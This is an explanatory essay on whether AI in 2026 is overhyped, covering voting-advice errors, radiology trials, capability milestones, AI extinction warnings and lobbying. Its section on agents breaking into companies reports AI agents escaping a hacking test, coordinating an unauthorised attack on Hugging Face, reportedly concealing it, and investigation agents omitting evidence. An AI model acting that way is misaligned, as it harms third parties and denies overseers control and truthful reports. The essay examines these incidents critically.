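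The chatbots of 2026 are much better than that model, but they still give bad advice about voting. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of the answers from Anthropic's Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter from Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth from ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to *AI Chatbots Gave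 Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. A study described in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix 2026) found fault with nearly a third of answers about voting, but that figure included incomplete answers.

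The number of people who lose a vote this way depends on how many ask, how often the answer is misleading, and how many act on it without checking. The test measured only the second of these. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey that McQue cites, but few of their conversations are about voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week. That could still be a lot of people, but nobody can say how many votes were at stake without knowing how many of them checked the answers.

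Experiments and evidence from practice differ most in breast-cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

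A randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women supports using AI in screening, although that experiment, taken alone, would count against it. Gommers and colleagues published the trial's full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

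The two studies are compatible. The experimenters set the error rate at 30% for the later mammograms to see what wrong advice does, while the Swedish trial tested a working product at its real error rate. Some of the Swedish radiologists may have overtrusted the AI too, but the cancers it helped them find outnumbered any that it led them to miss. The trial is weaker evidence about women's long-term health. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

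### What AI could do by December 2026

AI gave bad advice about voting, but its results in software, cryptography and mathematics show that its abilities are real. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, Claude and one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, was proved with AI. The same month, an AI system run by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

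But AI's best work is a poor guide to its ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch is a single employer with high standards, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the 17-point gap is a strong reason not to buy AI on standard test scores alone.

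*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of the question. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 14% failure rate is not an estimate of how often AI fails in general. They argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst, which is close to Newton's distinction.

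Small failures matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would finish a twenty-step job without error only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Agents can often catch and fix their mistakes, but this is easier when results are easy to check. A mathematician can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that passes a check, while a voter who asks for a registration deadline gets one answer and usually has no quick way to check it except to look up the deadline themselves.

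AI is still overhyped when its sellers present it as a dependable replacement for skilled workers. It is much less overhyped as a tool for finding things that someone can check, including weaknesses in other people's software.

### Agents that broke into real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. In an August report, METR estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

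Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents and Meta disclosed one. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had attacked three companies in May, according to *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026). McKay notes that one testing firm, Irregular, had been involved in cases at all four AI companies, and that the models had gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

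Many critics think these companies simply made a defective product and should answer for it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that headlines about machines going rogue distract from the real problem. The writer Eryk Salvaggio titled an essay on the subject *Models Don't Go Rogue*. In WIRED, Timnit Gebru compared AI to a bridge, whose builders are responsible if it fails. Even Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, blamed OpenAI's management and "not a bunch of agents", according to *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026).

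Others see a capable system acting beyond anyone's control. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) concedes that the agents were not superhumanly intelligent, but says they were well coordinated, very persistent and tried to cover up what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *Fragments*, the software developer Fowler (2026) repeats the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that, in hundreds of thousands of messages, the agents never asked a person whether what they were doing was all right.

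Gebru and Bessent are right about who is responsible. A company that loses control of its product is still liable for it, and nothing in METR's findings suggests otherwise. But the bridge comparison doesn't describe the danger well. A collapsed bridge has failed at its job, whereas these agents were good at hacking and hacked the wrong people, so a safety inspector who looked only for incompetence would have missed the problem.

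Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how AI can be both overhyped and dangerous. In its four cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models then came across evidence that the systems around them were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, though it was judging its own models.

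The harm in these cases therefore required both high skill and poor judgement. A less skilled model would have failed to break in, and an equally skilled model with better judgement would have noticed that the target was real and stopped. If companies improve their models' skill faster than the models' judgement, incidents like these will get worse even as the models make fewer mistakes.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse the evidence. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Relying on them alone would have produced a poor account of what the agents under investigation had done.

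These incidents also involved a different kind of overtrust from the experiments, where people believed fluent wrong answers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave very capable systems hacking tasks and trusted the barriers around the tests to contain them, but the barriers failed.

It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which had caused no known harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and says they had minimal effect. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out in total. Most of the information comes from the companies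 themselves, and Google's case took four months to become public.

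## Whether AI companies' extinction warnings are hype or a bid for favourable rules

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several people who build AI said publicly that it might kill everyone. Many critics who already thought AI was overhyped took this for more hype. In their view, such warnings make a company's product sound very powerful and may frighten politicians into writing rules that suit the company.

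The accusation combines four questions: whether the people giving the warnings believe them, whether the warnings are true, whether they help the companies sell, and whether they win the companies favourable rules. The answers can differ, since people may sincerely give a warning that is false, and a warning may attract investors even if it is true.

### Lee Vinsel's "criti-hype"

In a February 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept the industry's claims about what a technology can do, but present those capabilities as dangers instead of benefits.

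Vinsel's best-known examples concern social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff argued that technology companies use personal data to predict and steer people's behaviour. In the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, former employees said the platforms powerfully manipulate their users. Vinsel complained that there was little evidence the companies could do this nearly as well as they told advertisers, and that critics who repeated the companies' claims were doing their marketing for them.

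Vice later applied the idea to talk of AI doom, but it can also apply to the AI ethics camp. Someone who reads that a start-up's software can detect students' emotions, and condemns it as sinister, helps advertise software that may not work. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises a similar complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that scholars who say they care about suffering prefer to study new technologies that hardly anyone uses, partly because these attract citations and grants. Selwyn admitted that he felt this temptation too. He could easily have written more about emotion-detecting AI in classrooms, although hardly any schools had it.

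People who warn that AI could cause human extinction seem easier to accuse of hype, since extinction would require far more capable AI than anyone has built. Their warnings may feed hype now, but their central argument didn't come from a company's advertising. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines, and he was already wondering whether people could keep them under control.

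The label also stops fitting once a technology can do what its critics fear. Selwyn's summary cites facial recognition as a technology that scholars study for its "conceptual threat", but it is accurate enough for governments to use against protesters. Anyone who warned in 2025 that AI agents would soon break into companies was right, even though the industry was saying the same thing.

### The dispute of September 2026

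On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent about three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a "marketing stunt" and said executives usually tone down their fears for the press.

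Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with him within hours. He put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger also called the current risks low. Within days, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were urging a slowdown.

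*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list for anxious friends and relatives, quotes a passage from *The AI Con* that calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". According to the passage, both believe that AI's development is inevitable, that AI will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well "if we play our cards right". This fairly describes executives who warn about AI while building it, but not people who want to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which suggests he does not think AI's development is inevitable.

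Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes Gebru as saying that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty products. She says they are lobbying to police themselves so that courts cannot hold them liable under existing laws. A month later, on the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said the warnings carry a coded message that everyone gets utopia if "the good guys" control the machine god, and everyone dies if anyone else does.

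Marcus accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. But he argued in a post of 10 September that a decade of doom talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power was itself very dangerous. "Everytime they scream that AI is going to kill us all," he wrote, venture capitalists "toss in billions more".

In 2023 he was much more conciliatory, asking people who worried about AI not to fault one another for choosing the "wrong risks". That March he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he now lists among the doomers' publicity successes. The two positions are compatible, because in 2023 he was trying to hold a coalition together and in 2026 he was judging what it had achieved. But his new position depends on a claim about cause and effect that the old one didn't need.

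### Sincerity

People feared AI before today's AI companies existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Gebru recalls that when she asked Musk that same year why he didn't worry more about climate change, he said it wouldn't kill every human but AI could.

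OpenAI's founders can't have invented the fear of extinction to sell ChatGPT, because they voiced it seven years before ChatGPT's release. The fear was still useful to them, since, as Richard Seymour points out in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), it was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. But he thinks Coxon and Hubinger are speaking in good faith.

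Many people with much less to gain financially share the fear. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers benefit when their field seems important, but most don't own a large share of an AI company.

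A resignation is better evidence that a warning is sincere when the person risks losing more money by it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take them. Coxon left while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may also have given up a good deal of money, depending on how many shares he had already earned. Hubinger kept his job, but his statement is still persuasive because "we have no plan yet" is an odd way to promote a company that markets itself as careful.

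The researchers' sincerity is hard to doubt. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to prepare international tools for slowing AI down if it began advancing beyond human control. The executives' motives are harder to judge. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and even a chief executive who has held a belief for ten years may choose when to mention it.

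### Whether the warnings are true

A sincere warning can still be wrong. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that Hubinger's figure is not like a weather forecaster's 10%, which anyone can check against hundreds of past forecasts. But the lack of a record is no reason to put the chance near zero, and it is an equally good objection to certainty that nothing will happen.

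Marcus's better objection is that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to harm people would need some way to kill everyone, and he says he has never seen anyone from the existential-risk camp explain convincingly how it could. He makes the same complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he otherwise praises as a call to take AI risk seriously. His objection is a good reason to doubt that humanity will be extinct by 2030, but a weaker reason to dismiss existential risk as a whole, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

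Seymour thinks the theory fails at an earlier step. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and the doomers mistake a regular pattern in its output for a real cause. The distinction may matter in philosophy, but OpenAI's agents were a danger to Hugging Face whether or not they had goals of their own.

The attack shows that agents can do serious damage nobody asked for. But a break-in is still very far from human extinction, and neither side has evidence that would settle how likely AI is to cause extinction.

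### Whether danger sells

Warnings can be both true and good advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that the world's most valuable companies need to be selling its most powerful technologies. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He observes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the 2023 pause letter.

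Much better models and hundreds of millions of new users arrived over the same period, and either would attract investors without extinction warnings. Timing alone therefore can't show whether the warnings attracted investment, and Marcus's claim about venture capitalists has the same weakness. A researcher could separate the causes by showing investors identical descriptions of an AI company, adding an extinction warning to a random half of the descriptions, and asking how much each investor would pay for a share.

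The limited evidence is mixed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suspects the executives' motives but concedes that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A few days of falling share prices prove little, particularly as OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies apparently prefer to advertise everyday uses of AI, such as organising a book club, rather than its dangers.

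Investors and armies may respond differently from television viewers. Gebru mentions the defence contracts that AI companies want, and a general might well be attracted to a product because it is dangerous. A warning about a particular model probably helps sales more than a warning about extinction, because it describes something the buyer could use. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was alarmingly good at hacking, it also told security departments that it had the best hacking tool.

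Gebru's version of the sales theory is hard to test. She told Duran that the companies had been stepping up the rhetoric ahead of their share offerings and were now using it as an excuse not to hold the offerings. If the warnings serve the companies whether or not they sell shares, neither outcome could be evidence against her theory.

### Licensing and self-regulation

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture make two nearly opposite charges. Some say the companies want strict rules, such as a licence for every powerful model, because small competitors couldn't afford to comply. Others say the companies want to regulate themselves and escape the law. If a company fought licensing, that is evidence for the second charge and against the first.

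In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. That October, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. The suspicion is plausible because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and start-ups don't.

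Gebru and the law professor Zephyr Teachout both make the accusation about self-regulation. Teachout writes in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal ban on state AI laws. The companies' requests differed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

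The lobbying record of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2022 is mixed.

| Date | Company | What it did | Rules it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system | Looser |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | Stricter |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models | Looser |
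| August 2024 | Anthropic | Wrote that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs | Stricter |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Asked the White House for protection from state AI laws | Looser |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Looser |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53, a California law on safety plans and incident reports | Stricter |
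| July 2026 | OpenAI | Altman proposed an American-led forum to certify companies and safety standards | Stricter |

OpenAI has mostly asked for strict rules in general terms but opposed specific ones. This supports Gebru's view more than Sacks's, because a company that wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors would be unlikely to call government approval disastrous two years later. Anthropic has supported binding rules more often, and Rogelberg (2026) reports that Amodei is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. But SB 53 is poor evidence for Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which include Anthropic but not the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

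Policy experts also worry more about weak rules than strict ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, for instance by steering which problems politicians discuss. These are informed opinions about how influence works, and they don't measure how much it changed any law.

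The clearest case of self-regulation is the voluntary accord that AI executives signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mchunu (2026), in *Tremendous Self-Regulation*, says it provides for internal controls, internal safety teams, outside auditors and oversight committees on company boards, and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that six companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, as Pymetrics and HireVue did for their narrow audits. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, argues that self-regulation can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

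The accord gave the companies much of what Gebru accuses them of wanting, but it is less clear that talk of extinction won it for them. Trump's officials opposed strict AI rules in early 2025, when they thought the fears were greatly exaggerated, so they would probably have preferred self-regulation even if the companies had given no warnings. Warning of extinction is also a risky way to seek lenient rules, because it can lead to calls for stricter ones. The employees petitioned for the means to slow their own companies down, and Sanders wants to stop the companies altogether.

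### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Lennard thinks the executives' beliefs hardly matter, because talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds it suspicious that the September warnings came while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then reported their worries. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

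This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. It also fits how people voted two months after the warnings, when they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Nobody knows how they would have voted without the warnings.

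But the experiments showed people a few headlines, far less than months of news coverage, and measured worry among the public. A person can worry about two risks more easily than a Senate committee can find time for hearings on both or a foundation can fund work on both. Marcus estimates that doomers have raised close to a billion dollars. Whether this money came at the expense of work on present harms depends on what the donors would have funded instead, and many of them may have had no interest in facial recognition or hiring software.

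People in the existential-risk camp reply that they and the AI ethics camp have the same opponents. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in Time in August 2023 that society can address both present harms and extinction risks, and that some policies would help with both. The hacking incidents of 2026, which came from failures of oversight, are a good example. A law that required independent testing and prompt disclosure, and made developers pay for the damage, would have helped Hugging Face and would make a later, more dangerous system easier to catch.

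The overlap between the two camps is limited. An auditor who looks for signs that a model might escape human control won't notice that a hiring test is useless, and a pause in training the largest models wouldn't help swimmers in Toronto. The camps have to compete for lawmakers' time on those problems, but they want much the same thing on liability. People who fear extinction have good reason to support Gebru's demand that courts hold AI companies responsible under existing law.
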